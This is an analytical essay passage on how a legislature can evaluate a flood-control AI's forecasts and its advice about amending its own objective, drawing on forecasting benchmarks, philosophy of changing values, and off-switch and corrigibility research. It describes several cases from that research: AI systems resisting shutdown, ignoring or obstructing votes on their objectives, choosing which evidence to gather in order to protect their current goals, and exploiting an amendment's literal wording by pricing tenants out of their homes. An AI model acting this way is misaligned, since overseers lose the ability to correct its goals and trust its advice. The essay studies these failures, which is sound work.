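AI is now very good at forecasting ordinary events. ForecastBench is a running contest between AI systems and people. It uses the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent for something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best models scored 0.017 points worse than "superforecasters", people with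 outstanding forecasting records. By July, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

Critics dispute what these results measure. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, and Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters has reliably beaten that price. The flood AI would have no price to copy unless somebody set up a market on the amendment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but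 its objection is relevant to the assembly's problem because no database describes a country under policy Q.

Predicting what an intervention would change is a different skill. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilisations trade and fight. The researchers saved a game, altered something such as a treasury, and ran the game with and without the change. Eleven models predicted the difference. A model scored 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for predicting no effect. If the change raised a quantity by 10 and the model predicted a rise of 25, it was off by 15 and scored 1 − 15 ÷ 10 = −0.5.

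Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of a change better than chance but judged its size poorly, and models that did well at ordinary forecasts did not always do well at these. The assembly needs to know the size as well as the direction. If the AI correctly predicts more deaths under Q but predicts 100 when the true number is 40, the break-even weight is too high by about 17,000.

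Evidence from real policies is more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already established. On questions about whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, the models were right 69 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 94 percent and GPT-4.1 only 52 percent. The studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Yet the models were right only 39 percent of the time about a famous finding that fining parents for collecting children late from daycare increased lateness. The results of a goal amendment may depend on similarly counterintuitive reactions.

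Whoever scores a forecast about a new real-world policy also has to estimate what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked models and 12 people to predict the effects of five policy changes on a fact-checking scheme run by Weibo, a Chinese social network. It scored their predictions by comparing what happened with a statistical projection of activity without each change. An error in that projection would make an accurate forecast look wrong.

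### Checking for bias

The assembly can check for distortion by asking for forecasts of P and Q twice, first with the old objective described as current and the new one as the proposal, then with the labels swapped. The rivers are the same in both versions, so the forecasts should be too, provided that both questions specify how residents will react. If the AI predicts 100 extra deaths under Q in the first version and 40 in the second, the label is influencing its answer. The swap does not show which figure is closer to the truth. It also cannot detect any bias towards the old objective that came from training, because changing the label does not change the training. Detecting that bias would require a copy of the AI trained on a different objective.

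The assembly should also try a placebo, such as an amendment that only renumbers the clauses of the flood law. In the Freeciv experiment, models changed their forecasts as much for trivial alterations as for real ones. But in a smaller pilot in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy hardly changed when the question included an empty "if" clause. If the flood AI predicts 30 extra deaths from renumbering, members should be wary of its figure of 100 for the real amendment.

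Asking for logically related probabilities can expose other errors. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100 percent, but for 14 models they added up to more, by between 4 and 17 points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 they added up to less. Asking a model to be fair may not help much. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, when its pairs added up to 10 points too much.

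Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100 percent optimism and a sum below it pessimism, but swapping the two answers would leave the sum unchanged, so the sum alone cannot show the direction of a bias. The check also misses any consistent bias. If the true chance of more than 1,000 deaths under Q is 50 percent, an AI that answers 80 percent, and 20 percent for the opposite, will pass because its answers add up to 100 percent.

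The more related questions a biased AI answers, the harder it is to keep the answers consistent. Suppose the AI gives a 30 percent chance of a severe storm, a 90 percent chance of more than 1,000 deaths if the storm comes, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55 percent. If the AI says 70 percent when asked for the overall chance directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong.

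A second forecaster that does not hold the old objective can catch errors that the first makes consistently. Asking the same AI again is a poor substitute. In He's study, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent. Another company's model may not be independent enough either. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more similar as the models get larger, and most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested leaned the same way on economics. A hydrology institute with its own data would be a better choice, and it should make its forecast before seeing the AI's conclusion. When He falsely told models that analysts agreed a policy had no effect, their accuracy at predicting the direction of its effect fell from 72 to 34 percent.

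The assembly can also score the AI's past forecasts, as long as it records whether each was too high or too low, which a Brier score doesn't show. Suppose the AI's predictions of deaths were right on average for measures it favoured, but 12 percent too high for measures that the assembly adopted against its advice. That would suggest that its goals distorted its predictions, because unfamiliarity with those measures would more likely have caused errors in both directions. Testing a new AI on old questions is quicker, but the AI may already have access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how search results with the wrong dates can reveal them.

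A government that usually takes its AI's advice will rarely try the policies the AI opposes, so it will have few forecasts about those policies to score. It could get more by choosing a few river basins by lot to follow Q for several years while the rest keep P. The AI would forecast deaths and forced moves in both groups beforehand, and the assembly could later compare the predicted difference between the groups with the actual one.

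## Judging the amendment by the new goals or by both sets

Suppose these checks find no bias, and every member trusts the AI's figures for deaths, output and forced moves. A supporter of the amendment may then ask the AI to score both policies by the new objective, since the country will have to live under it. Q scores 487.6 and P scores 487, so the AI reports that the amendment is beneficial.

Anyone could have predicted this report too, because the proof about the old objective also works in reverse. Let *W(X)* be the expected score of policy X by the new objective. After the vote the AI follows Q, the policy with the highest new score, although P is still available. Therefore

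*W(Q) ≥ W(P)*

and the effect of the amendment, *W(Q) − W(P)*, must be zero or positive. By the old objective no amendment could come out ahead, and by the new one no amendment can come out behind.

The rival faction's amendment, which rewards the AI for forcing people to move, shows an even larger gain when judged by its own objective. Policy R scores 497 − 8.8 + 9 = 497.2, and P scores 491 + 4 = 495. The gain of 2.2 is nearly four times the 0.6 from the assembly's amendment, so an AI that scored each amendment by its new objective would recommend both, although they are opposites. Its approval is therefore no more informative than the original warning. Baqaee and Burstein's case for using final tastes doesn't justify this method, because they were looking back at past growth.

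In the extreme case, an amendment awards 1,000 points to every outcome. All policies then score the same, so the AI could leave the floodgates open all winter and scoring by the new objective would show no harm. If the amendment also awards one extra point for keeping the pumps switched off, it counts as a one-point improvement under the new objective, regardless of how many people drown.

A *bad* score by the new objective would be informative, because an AI that was free to return to P should never produce one.

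### Choices that change the chooser

People face the same difficulty in their own lives. Bricker pointed out in *Prudence* (1980) that a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another. Bykvist gives two examples in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). In one, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. The other, which he had already discussed in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), concerns marriage. If you marry, you will adopt such high standards for marriage that you will prefer to be single, but if you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will prefer to be married.

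The flood amendment resembles the career choice. With the old objective the AI prefers P, which it already follows, and with the new one it will prefer Q. Telling the philosopher to become a fiddler because he will be glad he did wouldn't help, since he would be equally glad to have gone to Oxford. Telling him to follow whatever preferences he actually has wouldn't help either. Bykvist objects that the right choice would then depend on which choice he makes, so he couldn't use the rule to decide.

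Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a more troubling example. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40, and a child conceived in three months would not face this risk. Deborah correctly predicts that if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait and have a different one, but this is a poor reason not to wait. Pettigrew argues that she would value the other child just as much once she had it, so her present preference for a child without the illness should decide the matter. This works for Deborah because nobody disputes that preference. In the assembly, letting the present objective decide would just repeat the AI's original warning.

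Bykvist's own solution is to compare how strongly the fiddler would favour the fiddler's life with how strongly the philosopher would favour the philosopher's. The philosopher's opinion of fiddling doesn't count. Bykvist calls this thinking "diagonally", and a table of the flood scores shows why.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old objective | **491** | 488 |
| New objective | 487 | **487.6** |

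The old objective would be in force with P and the new one with Q, so the diagonal comparison is between 491 and 487.6. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist, 2022) defends the same approach for someone who prefers her adventurous youth while she is young and her quiet old age once she is old. If she favours her youth to degree 4 when young and her old age to degree 2 when old, her youth was the better time for her. Part of the argument is that a period of life can't be good for you if you are indifferent to it while you are living it.

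This is plausible for people, because how much somebody loves her life is a fact about her, but it fails for the flood AI. Suppose the drafters add 10 points to every outcome's score under the new objective. The AI would rank all policies as before and still follow Q, but Q's score would rise to 497.6 and the amendment would now win, even though the extra points make nobody happier. The hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues makes the same comparison, and a drafter can always exploit it by adding enough points. If the amendment would make residents more content, the AI should include that in its factual forecast.

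Bykvist doubts that the conflict would disappear if everyone were fully informed, because what people would want with full information still depends on their personalities. Defining ideal preferences as those that track what is truly valuable would make the preferences redundant. The members of the assembly already accept the same forecast, and they still disagree about forced moves.

### Solutions that Pettigrew rejects

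Pettigrew considers three other solutions before offering his own. On one view, our values never change, only the things that satisfy them. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays values pleasure all week, so on Monday he should order chocolate for Friday. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not for larger choices. His character Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Police work would make her value conformity much more than she does now, and she would end up slightly more satisfied than in the other job. If only her satisfaction at the time counted, she would have to accept any change in her values, however drastic, for a slight gain. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she cares about now.

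Members of the assembly could likewise say that the country has always valued its people's welfare and that only the means have changed. Both sides might accept this, but they would still disagree about how much a forced move reduces someone's welfare.

Another approach is to follow the values one would *like* to have. Pettigrew enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel, so perhaps he should act on the wish. But such wishes can change along with the tastes, and someone whose tastes and wishes conflict could just as well give up the wish. For reflection that is supposed to improve already coherent values, Pettigrew asks whether we should judge the improvement "by the lights of the old values or the new ones". An assembly that appointed a committee to decide which objective it ought to want would face the same question.

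Another possible solution is to treat each person's values as her opinion about the one correct set of values. A change of values would then be a change of belief, which is easier to deal with. Pettigrew grants that some things are objectively worse than others, such as the destruction of the world compared with a scratch on his finger. But he finds it implausible that every comparison has a correct answer, including how *much* better one thing is than another, as this solution requires. Even if he is wrong and forced moves do have one correct weight, the assembly must settle what that weight is before using it to score the amendment.

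### Averaging the two objectives

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She decides for the group by taking a weighted average of their values, but she uses her present beliefs rather than averaging everyone's, as long as hers take proper account of what she knows about the others. He reasons that if I decide for a group using my own beliefs after learning theirs, the others may think me mistaken but can't call me unfair, because we were all trying to get the facts right. But if I use only my own values, I leave theirs out. By the same reasoning, the assembly can rely on one good forecaster for the number of deaths, but it can't use one party's weights for everybody.

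The assembly must adapt his rule before using it. The rule scores each outcome only by values that the person holds at some time in that outcome. If the amendment fails, the flood AI never has the new objective, so P scores 491 whatever the weights. If the amendment passes, Q scores between 487.6 and 488. The amendment would therefore lose at every weight, but adding 10 points to every outcome's score under the new objective could reverse the result, as it did for the diagonal comparison. Scoring both policies by both objectives avoids this, because both policies then gain the same number of points. The two objectives must still use the same units, and here both are measured in billions of output.

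Let *a* be the share of the weight that goes to the old objective. The amendment loses 3 by the old objective and gains 0.6 by the new one, so it wins if

*0.6 × (1 − a) − 3 × a > 0, which means a < 1/6*

If the old objective gets a fifth of the weight, the amendment loses by 0.12, and if it gets a seventh, the amendment wins by about 0.09. With equal weights, which might look like the impartial choice, the amendment loses by 1.2.

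Equal shares aren't impartial. The two objectives differ only in whether they give a forced move a weight of zero or 100,000, so averaging them equally creates a third objective with a weight of 50,000. No member has proposed that figure, and those who want 100,000 have no reason to accept it as neutral. Giving the old objective a one-sixth share makes the weight five sixths of 100,000, or about 83,000, which is the break-even weight again. Whoever chooses *a* therefore also chooses the weight on a forced move, and so decides the vote.

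### Who may set the shares

In Pettigrew's theory, the person choosing decides how much weight to give each of her selves, and he compares her present self to the chief executive of a company. She can rationally choose from a wide range of weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves with whom she shares memories and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefit her now.

Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* argues that this gives limited practical guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's rule supports either choice, depending on how much weight Fernando gives his present and later selves, and Pettigrew's advice to favour closer selves leads him to choose the charity.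 Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later prefer the charity. The same advice would have her commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and that Pettigrew's theory could easily accommodate this.

Both ways of setting the weights cause problems for the assembly. If values closer to the present ones count for more, the old objective has an advantage just because it is already in place, and a large reform starts further behind than a small one. If morally better values count for more, members must first agree on which objective is morally better. An AI that set *a* for them would be deciding the vote, and less visibly than if it gave a one-word verdict. The assembly has the authority to set *a* itself, but voting on *a* would amount to voting on the amendment.

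Pettigrew's analogy between a person and a group is also weaker when the group is a country. Deborah's present and future selves are all Deborah, and she will live with whatever she decides. The hundred people who would die under Q are mostly not among the 36,000 who would keep their homes, so a gain to one group doesn't compensate the other. A country's values also don't succeed one another as a person's do. Supporters and opponents of the amendment hold their values at the same time, and the losers will keep theirs after the vote.

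The argument from past sacrifice is weaker here too. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and has suddenly decided she would rather study physics. He thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, because her past selves' sacrifices got her the place to study physics. People in the towns the AI has already cleared also made a sacrifice, which made the rest of the country safer. But Blandine's younger self practised for a goal she held, whereas these people may never have shared the objective for which they lost their homes. Some of them may be the amendment's strongest supporters, so what is owed to them could be a reason to give the old objective less weight.

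A country also has to worry about tactical voting. Pettigrew sees little danger of it among a person's selves, because the theory uses their true preferences and not reported ones. An assembly that averaged objectives would have to use the ones its factions reported. If the amendment's supporters expected equal shares, they could ask for 200,000 per forced move to get an average of 100,000, the figure they wanted. Their opponents could then propose rewarding forced moves, which hardly anybody favours, to pull the average back.

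### Criticisms that both sides can use

An AI can criticise an amendment without relying on the old objective. Suppose switching to the new objective means resurveying every low-lying town and stopping work on the dikes until the survey is finished. The delay reduces output by another 1 billion and causes 200 more deaths, so Q now has an output of 497 and 1,200 deaths. Q then scores lower than P by both the old objective (485 against 491) and the new one (484.6 against 487). *W(Q) ≥ W(P)* no longer holds, because after the vote the AI can't go back to P without the delay.

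Since the amendment now loses by both objectives, it loses by every average of them, and nobody has to choose *a*. The warning could easily have been wrong, since the survey might have taken a weekend. The warning also suggests remedies, such as bringing in the new objective one river at a time. A member who weights a forced move above the break-even point, which has risen to about 167,000, could still vote yes. The delay would also count against a later vote to change back.

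Two sets of preferences can agree and still be a bad guide. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you the sorbet. The second gives you a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the chocolate slightly less, and then serves you the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate either way, but you should obviously order the first menu, because you will enjoy your dessert. Bykvist likewise rejects the principle that one life must be better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever you led. But these examples don't weaken the warning about the delay, because they depend on how much the person would enjoy each outcome, and installing an objective in an AI doesn't give anyone a comparable outcome to enjoy.

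Agreement can also mislead if it depends on different beliefs about the facts. Pettigrew describes a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, who favour an Italian restaurant over a Thai one. Isaak would love one of the Thai dishes but thinks it is probably not on the menu. Jeremy thinks it probably is, but he would still slightly prefer the Italian food. If they separately average their probabilities and their ratings of the meals, with equal weight for each person, the Thai restaurant wins by 4 to 2.5. Similarly, if opponents of the amendment expect a long delay and no other harm, and some supporters expect no delay but a lawsuit, they may no longer agree that it would do harm once they use a shared forecast. The two flood scores don't have this problem, because both use the same predictions.

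The two sides may also share a standard that neither objective contains. Suppose everyone in the assembly accepts that no district should face a yearly risk of death from flooding above 1 in 1,000. Both objectives count only total deaths, not where they occur. The AI predicts that the residents of one valley would face a risk of 1 in 400 under Q, whereas under P it would have moved them out. The AI didn't choose either policy for how it would do on this test, so the result wasn't guaranteed in advance. A shared standard only has to apply to the case in question; it doesn't have to rank every possible outcome, as the one correct set of values would.

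The AI has to apply the standard to both policies. Under P, 900 of the 60,000 people who stay on the flood plains die over 20 years. That is an average yearly risk of about 1 in 1,300, so some districts may well violate the standard under P too. Members should also say which standards they accept before the AI looks for violations. If there were 20 possible standards, each with an independent 10 percent chance of counting against Q but not P, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did. An AI that reported only that standard could make almost any amendment look bad.

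### When the wording defeats the purpose

The most useful warning for the amendment's supporters may be that its text won't do what they want. Suppose the text subtracts 0.0001 for each person who receives an *official removal order*. The drafters took this to be the same as being forced to move, because until now the AI has always used orders. But the AI also sets a flood levy on landlords. After the vote it adopts a policy, S, of issuing no orders and raising the levy in low-lying towns until rents rise and 50,000 tenants can no longer afford to stay.

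| | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, in billions | 500 | 498 | 497 |
| Deaths | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Official removal orders | 40,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| People forced to move, by orders or rents | 40,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Score by the amendment's text | 487 | 487.6 | 488 |
| Score by the supporters' weight on everyone forced to move | 487 | 487.6 | 483 |

S is the best of the three policies according to the text, so the AI follows it. Scoring the amendment by the new objective, as the text states it, gives a gain of 1 billion. The inequality guarantees that this method can't give a loss, but it covers only the objective that the AI actually follows. If the supporters apply their own weight of 100,000 to everyone who is forced out, S scores 497 − 9 − 5 = 483, against 487 if the amendment fails.

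They don't need the weight to see that something has gone wrong. Compared with P, policy S brings lower output, the same number of deaths and 10,000 more people forced from their homes. Opponents who care only about output and deaths would also reject S, because it scores 488 by the old objective and P scores 491. That is why the AI never used S before the vote.

The criticism depends on what the supporters meant. A member who objects only to officials ordering people out of their houses might be satisfied with 40,000 fewer orders, even if she was sorry about the rents. Others will think that a tenant whom the AI has priced out on purpose has been forced to move just as much as one who received an order. The AI shouldn't decide this for them, because if it claimed to know the supporters' true purpose, it could read its old objective into that purpose. It can report the orders and the rent-driven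 moves separately and ask the supporters whether they want to count both.

To give this warning, the AI must predict how it would behave under the exact words of the amendment. If it assumes it would follow the spirit of the law, it will forecast Q and miss the problem. The assembly could ask a separate team to look for the easiest way to score well under the text, much as a tax authority might ask an accountant to look for loopholes in a draft bill.

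If the supporters do want to count everyone, they can redraft the amendment to cover anyone who leaves home because of the AI's decisions. The AI's score for S then falls to 483, and it follows Q, the one of the three policies that the supporters had in mind from the start. Their opponents can still object to the hundred extra deaths.

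## When the old objective is only an estimate of what people want

So far the flood AI has been certain of its objective, but its designers could have made it uncertain. When they left forced moves out of the old objective, they were estimating what the country wanted. An AI that allowed for this could treat a vote by the elected assembly as evidence that the estimate was wrong. It might then judge an amendment either harmful or beneficial, which is the best reason to take an AI's warning seriously.

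Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. As LessWrong's page *value learning* explains, the agent considers every possible utility function and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. The probabilities change as the agent observes more. Suppose the flood AI considers only the old and new objectives, and gives the new one a probability of 0.2. The expected effect of moving from policy P to policy Q is then

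*0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.28*

This is the same sum as a weighted average of the two objectives, but the weight is now a probability, which evidence can change. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent with no way to learn more about its objective behaves as if it were certain of the average objective. If no evidence could change the probability, the flood AI would act as if each forced move definitely weighed 20,000, and its verdict would be as predictable as before.

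### Learning from the vote

Suppose the AI expects the assembly to pass the amendment with probability 0.9 if the new objective is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The chance that the new objective is right and the amendment passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that the old objective is right and the amendment passes anyway is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the amendment passes, the probability that the new objective is right therefore rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43, and the expected effect is

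*0.43 × 0.6 − 0.57 × 3 ≈ −1.46*

The vote has reduced the expected loss from 2.28 billion to about 1.46 billion, but the AI still calls the amendment harmful. It would reach the opposite conclusion if it thought the assembly had only a 0.02 probability of passing a mistaken amendment. The probability that the assembly was right would then rise to 0.18 ÷ 0.196, or about 0.92, and the AI would expect a gain of about 0.31 billion.

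As with the weighted average, the AI recommends the amendment only if the new objective has more than five-sixths of the weight. The table shows the expected effect, in billions, once the amendment has passed.

| Starting probability that the new objective is right | Assembly wrongly passes it 30% of the time | Assembly wrongly passes it 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.05 | −2.51 | −0.47 |
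| 0.2 | −1.46 | +0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.52 |
| 0.7 | +0.15 | +0.57 |

The AI can work this out before the vote by asking what it would believe if the amendment passed. Its forecast then depends on how the assembly words the question. With a starting probability of 0.2 and an error rate of 2 percent, an AI that is asked today whether Q is better than P will predict a loss of 2.28 billion. If it is asked what to expect if the assembly passes the amendment, it will predict a gain of 0.31 billion. The second question is more useful, since the amendment takes effect only if it passes. But if members vote yes because of the favourable answer, the vote becomes weaker evidence. If the forecast raised the chance of wrongly passing the amendment from 2 to 20 percent, the expected gain would become a loss of 1.09 billion.

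Like the weighted average, these sums work only if both objectives use the same unit. If the drafters multiplied every score under the new objective by 7, that objective would rank all policies as before, but Q's advantage would grow from 0.6 to 4.2. Using a probability of 0.43, the AI would then predict a small gain instead of a loss. The AI can't learn from a yes vote which scale is correct.

### When an AI should let people decide

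In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value, *U*, to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

*expected value if the human decides − expected value of the better of acting and switching off*

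A rational human allows the action only when *U* isn't negative, so waiting never makes the robot's expected result worse. It makes the result better if the robot thinks that *U* might be either positive or negative. With a human who makes mistakes, the robot needs enough doubt to compensate for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. It should wait when

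*σ² × (average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U) > |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)*

The right-hand side is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The left-hand side increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the true value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool does not meet the condition, because it has little uncertainty about where to go and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

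For the flood AI, the action is to keep following P. Compared with Q, this is worth 3 if the old objective is right and −0.6 if the new one is. Keeping P whatever the assembly decides has an expected value of 2.28. Leaving the choice to an assembly that wrongly passes the amendment 30 percent of the time is worth

*0.8 × 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 1.67*

With an error rate of 2 percent, leaving the decision to the assembly is worth 2.34. The AI therefore does better by ignoring the first assembly and deferring to the second. It also predicts a loss if the first assembly passes the amendment and a gain if the second does. So if an AI acts on its own estimates and warns that an amendment will do harm even after accounting for what the vote reveals, members should also worry that it has a reason to obstruct the vote. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the trade-off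 between an AI's uncertainty and human error to games with more players.

An AI may have good reason not to defer to a person, even a perfectly rational one. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version its code will work on. If the AI always waits for her approval, they earn 1 point on average. If it runs code for the old version without asking and waits for approval only when its code is for the new one, they earn 1.75 on average.

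The flood AI similarly knows more about floodways than the assembly, whose members may know more about what losing a home is like. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. This gives the AI a reason to share its factual forecast before the vote. A yes vote from members who have seen the predicted deaths is better evidence about their weights than one from members who think nobody will drown. But the AI should not share only part of what it has observed without caution, because Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication sometimes makes an AI defer less.

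### Where the circle returns

The AI may now judge the amendment favourably, but its judgment depends on numbers it had before the vote. The people who designed the old objective, or a method they chose, supplied both the starting probability of 0.2 and the list of objectives that the AI considers possible. If the designers had given the new objective a probability of zero, no vote could raise that probability, and the AI would predict a loss of 3 billion however reliable it thought the assembly was.

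This could easily happen by accident. Suppose the AI is unsure how much deaths matter but has never considered that forced moves might matter at all. Q has both lower output and more deaths than P, so no reasonable weight on deaths would make Q better, and the AI would have to treat every yes vote as a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found the same problem in simulations of robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. Robots that lacked some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often, and some would have done better by always obeying. Robots that considered irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have obeyed a first order if it had followed its own model. If it would often have disobeyed, the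 model is probably missing something.

Adding possible objectives to the list can also change the AI's verdict. If the AI moves 2 percentage points of probability from the old objective to one that gives each forced move a weight of 5 million, the average weight on a forced move rises from 20,000 to 120,000. That is above the break-even weight of 83,000, so the AI would favour the amendment before anyone had voted.

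An AI can be uncertain about people's values and still miss an error in its own design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot has a 10 percent chance of having a sign error in its reward function. There is also an independent 50 percent chance that the human's values make a certain action disastrous. When both happen, the robot ignores the human's order to shut down and she loses 50 points. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, and the most she can ever gain is 2. The robot has the correct probabilities for her values, but it doesn't allow for the sign error.

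The assumed error rate is also a design choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that her chance of approving an action is

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U ÷ β))*

The assembly makes more mistakes when *β* is larger. With *β* at 1 billion, it would wrongly pass the amendment about 5 percent of the time and rightly pass it about 65 percent of the time, and the AI would expect a loss of 0.22 billion if the amendment passed. With *β* at half a billion, the AI would instead expect a gain of 0.55 billion.

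The AI can't work out the correct *β* from the assembly's votes alone. A yes vote could come from an assembly that cares about homes and votes competently, or from one that doesn't really care about them and gets carried away by sad stories. Ten more yes votes could fit both explanations equally well. Nor can the AI rely on favouring the simpler explanation, as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) indicates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise notes that inferring both a person's goals and her rationality from her behaviour requires normative assumptions.

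The worst way to estimate the 30 percent error rate would be to count how many past votes had lowered the score under the old objective. The AI would then be defending that objective against the next vote by treating the assembly's past disagreements with it as errors.

Members can also look unreliable because they find the choice hard. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse people who must choose between options they consider incomparable. They may choose one option today and the other next month, and a machine designed to assume they can always rank the two will mistake this for irrationality. An assembly member who can't say how many homes are worth a life might vote differently in spring and autumn, and the AI would then give less weight to both votes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude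 that the AI must allow for preferences that leave some options unranked.

### Fully updated deference

An AI with sensible starting probabilities might still stop learning from votes. LessWrong's page *updated deference* describes this problem, known as "fully updated deference". If people's behaviour shows which objective is right, the AI can do better by studying them and then deciding for itself than by letting them decide.

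Suppose the flood AI could learn with certainty which objective was right by interviewing residents, at a cost of 0.01 billion. It would then keep P if the old objective was right and adopt Q if the new one was. The expected value relative to always following Q is 0.8 × 3 − 0.01 = 2.39, slightly more than the 2.34 from deferring to the more reliable assembly. The AI would therefore conduct the interviews and ignore the vote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The human's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their game, and they note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it could, and then decide.

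Ignoring the vote would do little harm if the AI always interpreted the interviews correctly. But suppose it wrongly concludes that a forced move weighs 15,000 and expects to learn nothing more from anyone. It will then treat 15,000 as settled and warn against every amendment that would change its behaviour, just as it did when it was certain of the old objective. An AI that foresees reaching this point may start resisting earlier. Convincing the AI that human behaviour is uninformative doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would then have no reason to defer.

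Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the problem, and Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one. He adds that even if they had ruled out the exactly correct objective, one that delivered 99.9 percent of the value would probably serve people much better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop learning well before it is certain, once gathering more evidence no longer seems worthwhile. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would have settled far from human values by then. According to the post, the two disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with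 a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

The disagreement matters most for an AI that can act against the vote. If the AI only gives advice, members can read the interviews and reject the AI's interpretation. Interviews in which most residents said they hardly minded moving would still be evidence against the amendment, even if the AI that conducted them would no longer change its mind.

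### Steering the evidence

Such interviews are good evidence only if the AI didn't choose them for the answers they would give. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent's current values can influence what it learns about values. In one example, an agent is evenly split on whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers, who it knows would say "cake". It chooses not to ask. Asking would make it value only cake, so it would earn 1 point for baking one. If it doesn't ask, it still half-values deaths and earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points for causing three.

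The flood AI could have a similar motive. If it will score the future by whichever objective it comes to accept, it expects 491 points if it learns that the old objective is right and 487.6 if it learns that the new one is. It would therefore expect a higher score from interviewing people in a city downstream, who worry about drowning, than from interviewing families on the flood plain.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action by the agent may change the probability it expects to assign to an objective later. The vote satisfies this rule. A yes vote, which has a probability of 0.42, raises the new objective's probability from 0.2 to 0.43, and a no vote lowers it to about 0.03, so the average weighted by the chance of each result is still 0.2. But an AI that is sure the city interviews will lower the probability should have lowered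 it already, and would then gain nothing by holding them. Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any particular fact, because an agent could otherwise avoid learning something like "the right objective is the one that is harder to satisfy".

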